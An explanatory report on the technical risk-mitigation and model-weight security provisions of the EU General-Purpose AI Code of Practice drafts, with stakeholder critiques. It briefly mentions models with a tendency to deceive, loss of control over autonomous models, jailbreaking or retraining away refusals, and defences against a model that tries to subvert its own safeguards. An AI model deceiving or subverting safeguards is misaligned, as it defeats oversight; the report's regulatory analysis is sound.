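# Technical risk mitigation in the first draft of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (November 2024)

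## What the first draft was and how its authors approached it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that AI companies can use to show they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024 and the final text in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it in four working groups. Working Group 3, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the part on technical risk mitigation, which covers the safeguards a company should put on its most capable models, how it should protect them from theft, and how it should decide whether to continue developing or releasing them.

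### The law behind the Code

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it covers AI systems, which are finished products such as software that screens job applications. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Every provider of such a model, meaning whoever develops it and places it on the EU market, must document it and adopt a copyright policy.

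The most capable models carry further duties. In the Act's terms these are general-purpose AI models with systemic risk: models capable enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU. A model falls into the class by presumption once its developer has spent more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) on training it. Its provider then owes four more duties under Article 55(1) of the Act, which the drafters reprinted in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024):

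- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

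Working Group 3 had to specify what the duties to mitigate risk and ensure cybersecurity require, since the AI Act gives little detail on either. Article 55(1) requires providers to mitigate risks but lists no safeguards and sets no maximum level of risk. It also requires "adequate" cybersecurity, without further detail.

In much of EU product law, harmonised standards set out in detail how to meet legal requirements. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a firm that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. No such standards existed for general-purpose models in 2024, and providers' duties under the Act were due to apply from August 2025. The Code's drafters called it a "bridge" until standards arrive. They cautioned that following it would not be conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and that providers would still have to deal with any systemic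 risk for which the Code had no specific provision.

### The working groups and their Measures

The AI Office, the Commission body that organised the drafting and oversees general-purpose models, appointed the working groups' chairs and vice-chairs, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, Working Group 2 covered the identification and assessment of systemic risks, and Working Group 4 covered the governance of those risks, including board responsibility, outside experts and incident reporting. Bengio chaired Working Group 3, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar as vice-chairs.

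Three of the draft's 22 Measures appear under Working Group 3's heading. Measure 12 covers mitigations, Measure 13 covers the Safety and Security Report (SSR), which is the basis for decisions about a single model, and Measure 14 covers those decisions. Measure 7 is also relevant. Under it, each Signatory (a provider that signs the Code) would adopt a Safety and Security Framework (SSF), a standing policy for assessing and mitigating systemic risks across its models. The draft places Measure 7 before the sections for Working Groups 2, 3 and 4, but the EU AI Office's official feedback form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), lists it under Working Group 3. That placement makes sense because Measures 12 and 14 mostly specify what an SSF must contain.

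Working Group 3's part of the draft relied on the work of two other groups. The safeguards in Measure 12 depend on risk indicators and severity tiers from Working Group 2's Measure 9, and Working Group 4 was responsible for deciding when a provider must send its reports to the AI Office. Much of the content of Measures 12 to 14 is therefore in other parts of the draft.

### Three levels, one of them empty

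The drafters planned the Code as a hierarchy. A Measure states a general duty, a Sub-Measure breaks it down into more detailed commitments, and a key performance indicator (KPI) is the specific evidence that a provider or the AI Office can use to check whether the provider has kept a commitment. Working Group 3's Measures 12, 13 and 14 have fifteen Sub-Measures between them but no KPIs. Measures 1 to 11 have no labelled KPIs either.

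In the drafting plan at the front of the European Commission's draft, the chairs explained why it lacked detail. They wanted broad agreement on structure and principles first, they had had "insufficient time" to work out detailed proposals carefully, and they meant to settle the details last so that the final text would reflect the latest developments. They added that any missing KPI was due to time constraints and the high-level nature of the draft, and was not a final decision.

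The first and third of these reasons would justify a thin draft even with unlimited time. The second is an admission that time was short, and it probably mattered most. As a result, a provider reading Measure 12 in November 2024 could learn what kinds of document it would have to write, but not how good the safeguards in them would have to be.

### The drafting principles and the if-then rule

The chairs offered six principles for later drafts in place of detail. The Code should fit EU law and values, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights. It should help apply the AI Act and take account of international approaches, such as the metrics of national AI safety institutes. Its demands should be proportionate to the risk. It should be future-proof. It should allow for the provider's size and give small firms and start-ups simpler ways to comply. It should support the wider AI safety community,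 for instance by getting providers to share tools and good practice.

Some of the drafting principles conflict with each other. Under proportionality, the chairs wanted Sub-Measures and KPIs to be hard to circumvent and specific enough that a provider knows how to satisfy them. Under future-proofing, they wanted the same provisions to be easy to revise as the technology changes. The chairs recognised this conflict and called for a balance. They proposed, among other things, that the Code refer to sources that other people keep up to date, such as incident databases and consensus standards. Matching obligations to risk can also conflict with easing them for smaller providers, because a start-up's model can be as dangerous as a large company's. The chairs promised simpler compliance only "where appropriate".

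The most important idea for technical mitigation comes under proportionality to risk, where the chairs suggested tying safeguards to the results of risk assessment through "if-then" requirements. If a provider's assessment shows that a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, guided by KPIs Z. In a hypothetical case, X might be the ability to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. Y might be a filter that blocks such requests, together with tighter protection of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). Z might be the share of expert attacks that the filter has to withstand in testing.

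A rule of this form applies only once the capability appears, so nobody has to agree beforehand on when or whether that will happen, and providers whose models lack the capability are spared the cost of complying. But the rule depends heavily on measurement, because if the tests miss X, the provider never has to apply Y. The chairs also wanted stricter provisions for *uncertain* risks of severe harm, which would partly address this problem. A provider facing such a risk would have to act against it or robustly demonstrate that the harm was extremely unlikely.

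The first draft gave only the form of the rule. Working Group 2 had listed kinds of dangerous capability, including cyber offence, but had set no thresholds. Under Measure 12, each provider would map its own indicators or tiers (X) to mitigations (Y) in its Safety and Security Framework (SSF). The drafters would supply Z later.

The chairs of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 also wrote that their whole part of the draft assumed there would be only a small number of models with systemic risk and a small number of providers. They said that if those numbers grew, later drafts might need significant changes, such as a more detailed system of tiers focused on the models with the largest risks. The assumption mattered because the duties are costly to carry out and because the presumption of systemic risk is based on a fixed threshold of computation. As developers train larger models, more of them will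 cross that threshold unless the Commission changes it, which the Act allows.

### The consultation and the complaint about haste

Before the draft appeared, a consultation had drawn nearly 430 submissions, and the AI Office had held a separate workshop for providers of general-purpose models. In the next round, the four groups met between 18 and 21 November, all participants met in a plenary on 22 November, and written comments were due at noon on 28 November, two weeks after publication.

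Participants had to send those comments through the EU AI Office's form, with one response per organisation. They gave each Measure and Sub-Measure one of four ratings: it should be removed entirely, it needed substantial editing or clarification, it needed light editing or clarification, or it was close to where it needed to be. They could then use three text boxes to explain the rating, suggest improvements, and propose a KPI. Each box held 500 characters (roughly 80 words) in the parts on systemic risk and 2,000 in the parts on transparency and copyright. Working Group 3's part alone had 19 provisions and 57 boxes.

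The ratings show how much change respondents wanted but not its direction, which they could explain in the short boxes. A company that found Measure 14 far too strict and a campaign group that found it far too weak would both tick "substantially edited". At the end of the form, the AI Office asked eight broader questions about Working Group 3's part and allowed 2,000 characters for each answer. In the two most direct questions on the form, it asked which safety and security measures were disproportionately burdensome and which were essential. Respondents could also attach documents. The AI Office received 354 responses.

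CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, complained that the process was rushed and pointed out that model developers made up only 4% of the participants.

The association had a good case that the process was rushed. Work on the draft had begun only in October 2024, and the chairs themselves had cited a lack of time. Two weeks is a short time for an organisation to agree on a position on 22 Measures, most of them new to it.

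The 4% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Hundreds took part in the process, which was open to academics, rightsholders, civil society, member states and firms that build on other companies' models. Few companies develop general-purpose models, and fewer still develop models with systemic risk, so one would expect them to hold a small share of the seats. The number of seats also doesn't measure influence. The developers had their own workshop before the draft came out, and the European Commission named both the workshop and the public consultation as a basis for the text.

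By its own count, ACM Europe, the European arm of a professional society for computing, had 8 of its 12 recommendations taken up by the drafters. This suggests that the chairs used outside submissions despite having little time. But others among the 430 may well have asked for the same things, so ACM Europe's submission may not have been the reason for the changes. The count also doesn't address the complaint about haste.

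### From the draft to the Code in force

The later history of the text is quickly told:

- **December 2024:** second draft.
- **March 2025:** third draft.
- **10 July 2025:** final Code, about two months later than planned.
- **2 August 2025:** the Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **2 August 2026:** the AI Office gains the power to enforce them.

The final Code has three chapters, and the one on safety and security continues the work of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed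 only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Other providers must show by other means that they meet the same duties.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the AI Office can now enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including the additional ones for systemic risk. The office can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a provider to reduce a risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. SCL's *EU General-Purpose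 AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. These questions were central to Working Group 3's subject. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted above all to know how companies keep people, or an AI, from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026).

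*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further detail about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their security and safety practices in response. It also reports on an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament called for full enforcement of the Act and the Code. The signatories complained that the most demanding obligations rely on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

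## Matching safeguards to the level of risk

Under the first draft, a Signatory would apply the if-then rule through its Safety and Security Framework (SSF), which Measure 7 required it to adopt, implement and make available. A Signatory that expected severe risks from its models would need a more comprehensive SSF, with stronger commitments, than one that expected mild risks.

### The mapping and its two demands

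Under Measure 12, the provider would include in its SSF a "mapping" of safeguards to levels of risk. The mapping would list the safety and security mitigations that the provider considers proportionate to each systemic risk indicator or tier of severity. Systemic risk indicators are signs, such as a test score, that a model may enable a route to large-scale harm. Tiers of severity are levels into which the provider sorts dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk. Much of the mapping's value comes from writing it early, because a company with a finished model and a launch date has strong reasons to decide that modest safeguards are enough.

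The draft required the provider to design the mapping to keep systemic risks below an intolerable level, and to describe how it would minimise risk beyond that.

Companies had to minimise risk further even when a model was already below the intolerable level. But this duty was weak, because a company only had to describe its plans and the draft did not specify when risk would be low enough. The main limit on the duty was the general principle that burdens should not be excessive.

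### Who decides what is intolerable

Under Sub-Measure 9.3, the provider sets its own tiers and uses them to sort the dangerous capabilities, propensities (such as a tendency to deceive) and other sources of risk it has identified. At least one tier must be a level at which the risk would be intolerable without appropriate safeguards. The draft gives no thresholds and does not specify who judges what is intolerable, so in effect the provider would judge that too. The provider is supposed to build on AI Office guidance, but only "where available".

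The weakest point of Measure 12 is that companies set their own risk tiers. A company that set its intolerable tier very high would have to put few safeguards in place, and two companies with equally dangerous models could end up with quite different safeguards. The AI Office would still have access to every SSF, providers would publish them under Measure 22, and the Act's own duty to mitigate systemic risk applies however a company draws its tiers. Outsiders could therefore spot a lax tier, but the Code would set no numerical threshold to compare it with.

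### Three kinds of safety mitigation

Sub-Measure 12.1 covers safety mitigations, which protect against harm from the use of a model. (Sub-Measure 12.2 deals with theft.) The drafters named three kinds:

- changes to the model's behaviour, such as training it to refuse certain requests;
- safeguards around the model when a company deploys it in a system, such as a filter that checks requests and answers;
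- countermeasures and other safety tools for people outside the company, such as software that helps a bank detect AI-written fraud.

The examples here are illustrations, since the draft gave none. Under the draft, mitigations "could entail" these three kinds, so a provider could choose among them if its choice was proportional to the indicator or tier.

The three kinds of safeguard fail in different ways. Users can sometimes jailbreak a model, tricking it into answering requests it should refuse, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. A filter usually runs on the provider's own servers, so it no longer protects anyone once the provider publishes the weights. Tools for outsiders keep working whatever happens to the model, but only if the outsiders adopt them. Providers of open-weight models therefore have fewer dependable options. The draft lists release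 strategy and the "potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that affect risk, but Sub-Measure 12.1 has no separate provision for open-weight models.

Sub-Measure 12.3 would require providers to describe the limitations of their existing mitigations and say where no appropriate mitigation yet exists for an indicator or tier. Without this information, a table with a safeguard in every row can look complete even if some of the safeguards barely work. Publishing a list of gaps could help an attacker, but Measure 22 would let providers redact information that would substantially increase systemic risk.

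Under Sub-Measure 12.4, the provider would set out how it checks that its safeguards still fit the risks as conditions change, for example through better capability elicitation (methods for drawing out everything a model can do) or new cyber threats. The draft sets no interval for these checks. The process is meant to go beyond the assessment of the whole SSF, for which the draft cites Measure 17. The annual SSF assessment is in Measure 16, though, so the cross-reference looks like a mistake.

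### An invented example

Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that people with no training in biology can use it to correctly plan most of the steps towards a biological weapon. The company, test and four-tier scale are made up, but the entries follow the first draft.

| Provision | Entry in the company's framework |
|---|---|
| Indicator (9.2) | Untrained people plan most steps correctly with the model's help |
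| Tier (9.3) | Tier 3 of 4, intolerable without safeguards |
| Model behaviour (12.1) | Train the model to refuse requests for help with dangerous pathogens |
| Safeguards around the model (12.1) | Filter requests and answers, and give only vetted laboratories fuller access |
| Tools for others (12.1) | Offer sellers of synthetic DNA a tool for spotting dangerous orders |
| Security (12.2) | Protect the weights more tightly |
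| Further reduction (12) | Remove the most dangerous material from the next model's training data |
| Gap (12.3) | No reliable way to catch someone who spreads the task over many accounts and harmless-looking questions |
| Review (12.4) | Repeat the tests when researchers find better ways to draw out capabilities |

By writing down the gap, the company complies with Sub-Measure 12.3. Whether it may release the model anyway is a matter for Measure 14.

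A rival could obtain the same test result, assign it to tier 2 and rely on refusals alone. It would have to defend that choice as proportionate, but the draft contains no threshold that could be used to prove the choice wrong.

### The questions the drafters left open

The drafters knew the tiers were unfinished, and under Sub-Measure 9.3 they asked what the tiers should be and whether a standard or consensus was already forming. ACT (The App Association), a trade association for app developers, answered on the EU AI Office's form that the drafters should use common terms such as "low", "medium" and "high", but added that predetermined tiers might not always be appropriate. These labels would not have helped much, because the hard part is deciding which test result makes a risk "high".

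They also asked whether "severity" was the right word. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a "tier of severity" could mean a level of overall risk or only how bad the harm would be if it happened. ACT wanted to keep "severity", which it thought people understood. But the ambiguity matters because, if tiers reflect only the size of a possible harm, an unlikely catastrophe will always rank above a smaller harm that is already happening.

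At the end of Working Group 3's part of the form, the EU AI Office asked which mitigations respondents recommended before deployment, as a result of evaluations, and which afterwards, such as filtering while the model runs. It asked what safety tools society needs beyond providers' own mitigations, and what providers were doing to support them. It also asked for examples of frameworks and reports that do not overburden smaller providers, and how providers share good practice on mitigations. The form's final pages have three more questions about how Measures 6 to 22 would affect providers' safety work, open-source models and small firms.

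ACT suggested a template SSF for small firms and sharing good practice through international standards bodies. It left blank the questions about recommended mitigations and tools for society, along with every text box on Measure 12 and its Sub-Measures, but commented at length on Measure 14, which it wanted to delete. The blanks may reflect a lack of time or expertise, but they also suggest that Measure 12 was so vague that a trade association saw no need to comment on it.

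### Which risks to mitigate

The mapping applies to the systemic risks that a provider identifies, so debating which risks to list also means debating safeguards. The draft listed six: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over autonomous models; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. Signatories had to treat these as systemic and could add others.

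Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, objected in *EU AI Act* (2024) that some of these risks depend too much on context. It argued that nobody can meaningfully evaluate or mitigate large-scale persuasion at the model level, before knowing who will use the model and for what. It also called loss of control speculative and described biological and similar weapons as a remote concern. It was more worried about unintentional harm from hasty commercial deployment, such as faulty AI-written code bringing down critical systems.

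The objection about context is only partly right about the safeguards, because two of the three kinds in Sub-Measure 12.1 operate outside the model and Sub-Measure 12.3 lets a provider say that it has no adequate mitigation. The objection is stronger against the indicators, because if no test of a model can predict large-scale manipulation, the provider has nothing reliable to map safeguards to. The chairs later conceded some of this in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, where they wrote that in select cases a provider might be able to assess a risk but not mitigate it.

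*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), published the month after the first draft, surveyed 76 experts about 27 mitigations. The experts worked in fields that included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes and discrimination, and they judged a broad range of the mitigations effective and technically feasible. That counts against the view that little can be done. But the three that stood out were sharing incident reports and security information, third-party audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. These are ways to find and report problems rather than changes to a model or filters around it, so the survey doesn't show that model-level safeguards work against manipulation. It also measured expert opinion rather than how well the mitigations worked in practice.

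CDT Europe, a Brussels-based civil society organisation that works on human rights in technology policy, feared that speculative risks would crowd out evidenced ones. It argued that providers would concentrate on the risks the Code names, and that the list favoured potentially severe risks of unclear likelihood. Discrimination came last and was narrowly defined, while privacy violations and AI-generated sexual abuse material were not among the six, despite clear evidence of harm. (The drafters had mentioned privacy as a possible addition and had asked how to handle abuse material.)

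Measure 12 did not let a provider skip discrimination, since the mapping had to cover every indicator or tier, and the draft did not say that the order of the list was a ranking. But CDT Europe was right about the general direction. The drafting principles called for stricter provisions for uncertain risks of severe harm, so the weight given to harms that had not yet happened was deliberate. That weight is reasonable for irreversible harms, and waiting for proof would defeat the purpose of the if-then rule. The case against it depends on how little evidence there is, and CDT Europe relied on reviews from 2024, which cannot settle the question for more capable models.

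On the EU AI Office's form, ACT repeatedly asked that providers instead consider only risks that are foreseeable and reasonably related to a model's intended uses. This would have defeated much of the purpose of the mapping, because no provider intends its model to help build a weapon.

CDT Europe also worried that mitigations would restrict lawful speech. Research towards a vaccine can resemble research towards a weapon, and every political campaign tries to persuade. It therefore wanted providers to prefer mitigations that don't depend on analysing content, such as monitoring how users behave. The drafters recognised that many dangerous capabilities are also useful, and the general principles included respect for the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects free expression. But Measure 12 did not require providers to check how often their safeguards block legitimate requests, so a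 provider could have met its ceiling on biological risk by refusing most questions about viruses.

ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, thought the drafters had reduced mitigation to a technical exercise. It wanted them to add societal measures and take account of fundamental rights. Governance was Working Group 4's subject, so some of this criticism is about how the AI Office divided the work. The criticism is stronger for discrimination, because a filter does little to help someone whom a welfare office has wrongly turned down on a model's advice. That person needs a way to appeal. Of the measures in Sub-Measure 12.1, tools for outsiders come closest to a societal one, but they are also technical.

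ALLAI also opposed the phrase "substantial systemic risk", which appears in the preamble to the systemic-risk rules and in Measure 20. It argued that systemic risks are substantial by definition and can't be sorted into degrees of significance. The drafters had not defined "substantial", so providers could have disagreed about when it applied. But the argument against degrees goes too far, because without degrees there can be no tiers, and a provider would have to apply the same safeguards to every systemic risk, however likely or harmful.

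### Lighter duties for small providers

ACT supported the drafters' promise of simplified compliance for small firms and start-ups. In its answers to the EU AI Office, it also asked for templates and for compliance tiers based on a firm's size as well as the model's risk.

ALLAI wanted equally rigorous safety, testing and mitigation rules for firms of every size, arguing that a dangerous model is dangerous whoever makes it. CCIA Europe, whose members include large technology companies, also objected to lighter rules for smaller firms, but on legal grounds. In *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, published on its Disruptive Competition Project policy blog, it argued that the EU's legislators had already rejected different treatment for smaller actors because the Act is meant to make all models safe. Large companies also have a commercial interest in that position, since lighter rules would help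 their smaller competitors.

CCIA Europe's legal argument is only partly right. Article 55 does not exempt small firms from the duty to mitigate systemic risk, but Article 56(5) requires a code's performance indicators and reporting commitments to reflect differences in size and capacity. The Act therefore allows lighter paperwork for small firms but gives no comparable basis for weaker safeguards. The first draft blurred this distinction. The drafters promised simplified compliance, but wrote in the same paragraph that detailed assessment and mitigation matter more where a provider lacks relevant expertise, and both statements could have applied to a start-up with no safety team.

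### What later versions kept and changed

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* replaced "tiers of severity" with "risk tiers". Providers could define the risk tiers by capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or a combination. They would have to justify the tier they called unacceptable and, where possible, use a scale that allowed comparison between companies. They would also have to explain why their mitigations should reduce the risk to an acceptable level with a margin of safety.

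The chairs also added KPIs, though not very demanding ones. One was the percentage of risk tiers for which a provider had either described mitigations or stated that none yet existed, with a target of 100%. A provider could therefore have met the target by stating that no mitigations yet existed for any tier.

Safety mitigations now had their own commitment, Commitment 11. Signatories would implement state-of-the-art mitigations in proportion to the risk and reduce it to acceptable levels. Some respondents had wanted to know which mitigations the Code required. The chairs offered six for providers to consider, including cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and restricting a model to vetted users. They declined to make any of them compulsory, explaining that the field had few established solutions and that a fixed list could become outdated or even harmful. They also encouraged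 providers to consider the benefits a mitigation might destroy, which partly addressed the concern about lawful uses.

The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), kept this approach. Under Commitment 5, safety mitigations must be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" such as jailbreaking or retraining. Providers must also consider how they release the model, so a safeguard that is adequate on a company's own servers may be inadequate for an open-weight model. The list of examples, all still optional, grew to eight and now includes defences against a model that tries to subvert its other safeguards.

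Providers still set their own tiers, but they must now define them by capabilities, make them measurable and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. Their frameworks must outline the mitigations they would need at each tier. The safety margin must allow for tests that underestimate the model and for users who get around the safeguards. The rule on tiers no longer includes the aim of a scale for comparing companies.

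Small firms got simpler reporting but still had to implement appropriate safety mitigations. The phrase "substantial systemic risk" was still in the second draft but does not appear in the final recitals. Samwald and colleagues also encouraged targeted methods, such as those that reduce biological risks without unduly harming useful biomedical capabilities.

The final Code moved the duties in Sub-Measures 12.3 and 12.4 elsewhere. Providers now describe the limitations of their safety mitigations in the report on each model, and they reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, the safeguards become materially less effective. But Commitment 5 has no direct counterpart to the requirement to describe how risk will fall further once it is below the ceiling. Safety mitigations are now meant to make the risk acceptable, by criteria that the provider sets and justifies.

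## Protecting model weights from theft

Refusals and filters offer little protection once a thief has copied a model's weights, and the provider can't recall the copy or close the thief's account. Working Group 3 therefore treated harm from possessing a model (Sub-Measure 12.2) separately from harm from using it (Sub-Measure 12.1).

Under Sub-Measure 12.2 of the first draft, a Signatory would set out in its Safety and Security Framework (SSF) how it will protect its models from theft. This partly specifies the duty to ensure adequate cybersecurity in Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act. The level of security should be proportional to the indicators or tiers of severity in the Signatory's risk mapping.

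The Sub-Measure is narrower than the Act in one respect. It deals only with possession, whereas cybersecurity normally covers sabotage as well as theft. An intruder could tamper with training data to make a model misbehave without taking anything. The Sub-Measure would not cover this, but the provider's duty under the Act would.

### What a provider would protect, and when

The Sub-Measure covers unreleased weights and the unreleased assets and information needed to train or use the model. The draft gives no examples, but training code and unpublished training methods would fit. Weights are more valuable to a thief, because running a finished model costs far less than training one. A thief who had only the methods would still need the chips and data to build an equivalent.

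Providers would start protecting the weights during development, before they have assessed the risks well enough to justify a deployment decision. If a provider then releases the model but keeps the weights private, as with a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, protection would continue during and after deployment. It would not need to continue once the provider publishes the weights, because anyone could then download them.

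Security that starts early in training is hard to keep proportionate, because the right level depends on the model's tier, the tier depends on tests, and a half-trained model has not yet been through most of them. Under Sub-Measure 11.2, the provider would gather evidence at milestones during training, for example each time effective compute grows four-fold, but between milestones it would have to guess the tier. Preparing for the tier that the finished model will probably reach is safer, because secure hardware and staff checks take time to put in place, but the draft did not require this.

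The exemption for open models is also loosely worded, because it applies to models with openly released weights "or related assets". Read literally, it would let a company stop protecting its unreleased weights once it had published its training code. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, since the Sub-Measure begins by protecting unreleased weights.

### The suggested protections

The draft lists four kinds of protection that a provider's plan "could entail":

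- securing weights and related assets in storage, in transfer and in use, including at the hardware level where appropriate;
- controlling and monitoring access, and hardening the interfaces through which people and programs reach the weights;
- testing the defences through continuing red-teaming, in which friendly attackers try to break in, and through accredited security reviews;
- screening for insider threats.

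Encryption protects model weights well during storage and transfer. Weights in use are harder to protect, because a chip normally has to decrypt them before calculating with them, and anyone who controls the machine may then be able to copy them. Some processors can keep decrypted data in an isolated area that even the machine's operator cannot read, a technique known as confidential computing.

A hardened interface lets people use a model without letting them copy its weights. One method, which the chairs named in later versions, is to cap the rate at which data can leave. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, a thief who can extract 10 megabytes a second will have all of them in a little over a day. At 10 kilobytes a second, the theft would take more than three years. The lower cap would still allow over a thousand words of text a second, enough for a research team but far too little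 for a service with millions of users.

Encryption and rate caps do less against an engineer whose job requires direct access to the weights, which is why the list includes screening.

The list covers the right subjects but doesn't specify how strong each protection must be. For example, a password and a vault that two officers must open together are both forms of access control, and a provider could not tell from Sub-Measure 12.2 which one a given tier required.

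### Which standards should apply

The drafters knew this was missing. They included only two open questions in Working Group 3's part of the draft, both about security. They asked which cybersecurity and information security standards should apply at each indicator or tier, and how standards for these models should differ from those in other fields.

A difference is justified because an AI company can't disable stolen weights the way a bank can cancel cards whose numbers are stolen. Much of the harm may also fall on the public rather than the company, so a company that bases its security budget on its own likely losses will spend too little.

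ACT, the app developers' association, recommended international risk-management standards, including ISO 27001, in answer to a similar question about standards elsewhere on the EU AI Office's form. It also recommended deferring to AI-specific technical standards as they develop. ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, requires a company to identify its risks, choose controls to deal with them and keep the process under review. But the company decides how much risk to accept, so two certified companies can have very different defences. Certification can show that a provider manages security systematically, but the standard doesn't specify what protection a model in the highest tier needs.

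In the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), the computing society named four existing frameworks:

- the MLSecOps framework of the Institute for Ethical ML;
- MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques;
- OWASP's list of the ten main security risks in machine learning;
- the machine learning security principles of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

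These are more useful for the question about other fields, because three of the four deal with machine learning. But they mostly describe threats and good practice, and do not rank defences by strength. The committee also wanted the Commission to have the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC or ETSI develop EU cybersecurity standards to support the Act and the Code. Those standards could have set security levels, but the Code was meant to cover the period before they existed.

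ALLAI objected to relying on ISO standards, which participants had mentioned several times at a meeting of Working Group 3. Citing a policy brief by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, it argued that such standards alone could not deal with risks to fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. This is a fair point about the mapping as a whole, but it has little bearing on Sub-Measure 12.2, because nobody had proposed using ISO 27001 to prevent discrimination.

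None of these answers matched a level of protection to a tier.

### Models meant for open release

CDT Europe thought it sensible to exempt published open-weight models, but pointed out that these models also go through a period before release, unless their developers build them collaboratively in public. It found the draft unclear about what secrecy, if any, developers had to maintain during that period. It argued that strong technical security for weights they intended to publish would be a substantial burden with little benefit, and asked the drafters to clarify the duty.

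Under the draft, weights need protection until the provider has assessed the risks well enough to justify deployment, even if the provider plans to publish the weights. Nobody can reverse an open release, so a bad test result can only make a difference before the release. If late tests show that a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, for example, the developer can cancel the release, but this only helps if nobody already has a copy.

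That answer works well for a company that trains a model privately and then publishes it, but less well for a project that shares intermediate versions during training. Such a project would have to change how it works to keep its weights secret. The draft also left unclear whether each shared version would count as a release that needs its own risk assessment. Few such projects would be affected, since the presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25 training operations, and proportionality would allow light protection for a low-tier model.

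CDT Europe was therefore right to ask for clarity, but it underrated the benefit of keeping a model's weights secret before the model is tested. Its argument about cost is strongest for a model no more capable than one already available for download, because a thief would gain almost nothing by stealing such a model.

The chairs clarified the duty in the second draft, though not as CDT Europe had hoped. Providers would have to apply security measures from before training until they either securely deleted the weights or openly released them, so developers of open models would have to protect their weights until release.

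### How the second draft turned suggestions into requirements

Respondents had asked for more concrete mitigations, and the chairs added them in the December 2024 draft, expanding a single paragraph on security into Commitment 12, which contains seven Measures.

| Subject | First draft, Sub-Measure 12.2 | Second draft, Commitment 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers to withstand | Not specified | Highly motivated, well-resourced non-state groups, and insiders |
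| Storage and transfer | Protection, without details | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, a register of all devices and locations holding weights, dedicated storage devices |
| Use | Hardware-level protection as appropriate | Decryption only into temporary memory, and confidential computing "once available and practical" |
| Access | Control, monitoring and hardened interfaces | Authorised people and software only, with multi-factor authentication and regular audits |
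| Testing | Red-teaming and accredited reviews | Both of these, frequently, plus rewards for outsiders who find flaws |
| Insiders | Screening | Background checks and staff training |
| Force of the list | "could entail" | "will include" |

The most important change was to specify which attackers security measures should stop. The chairs used five security levels for model weights defined by RAND, an American research organisation, according to how capable an attacker each level should stop. Signatories would have to meet level 3. If they expected a state to try to steal the weights, they were encouraged, but not required, to aim for level 4 or above.

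This answered the question about standards, but it set one security level for every model. A provider whose model had just entered the systemic-risk class would need the same minimum security as one whose model could help design weapons. The second provider would not have to protect its weights against a foreign intelligence service, though they would be an obvious target. The chairs wrote that they believed the level was appropriate and expected feedback on it.

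The chairs also added two security KPIs, each with a target of 100%. One measured the share of access points with the required controls, and the other measured the share of copies of the weights that were protected. The chairs dropped all KPIs in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

### The providers' joint paper

In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of model providers objected to the added detail, describing Commitment 12 as "overly prescriptive" and asking the chairs to revise it significantly. The paper is about the second draft, so it doesn't show what these companies thought of Sub-Measure 12.2 in the first.

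The document does not name the companies that endorsed it. Google's German subsidiary filed it in the German parliament's lobby register. The register entry, Google Germany's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), lists 25 February 2025 as the date the document went to the federal ministry for digital affairs and transport.

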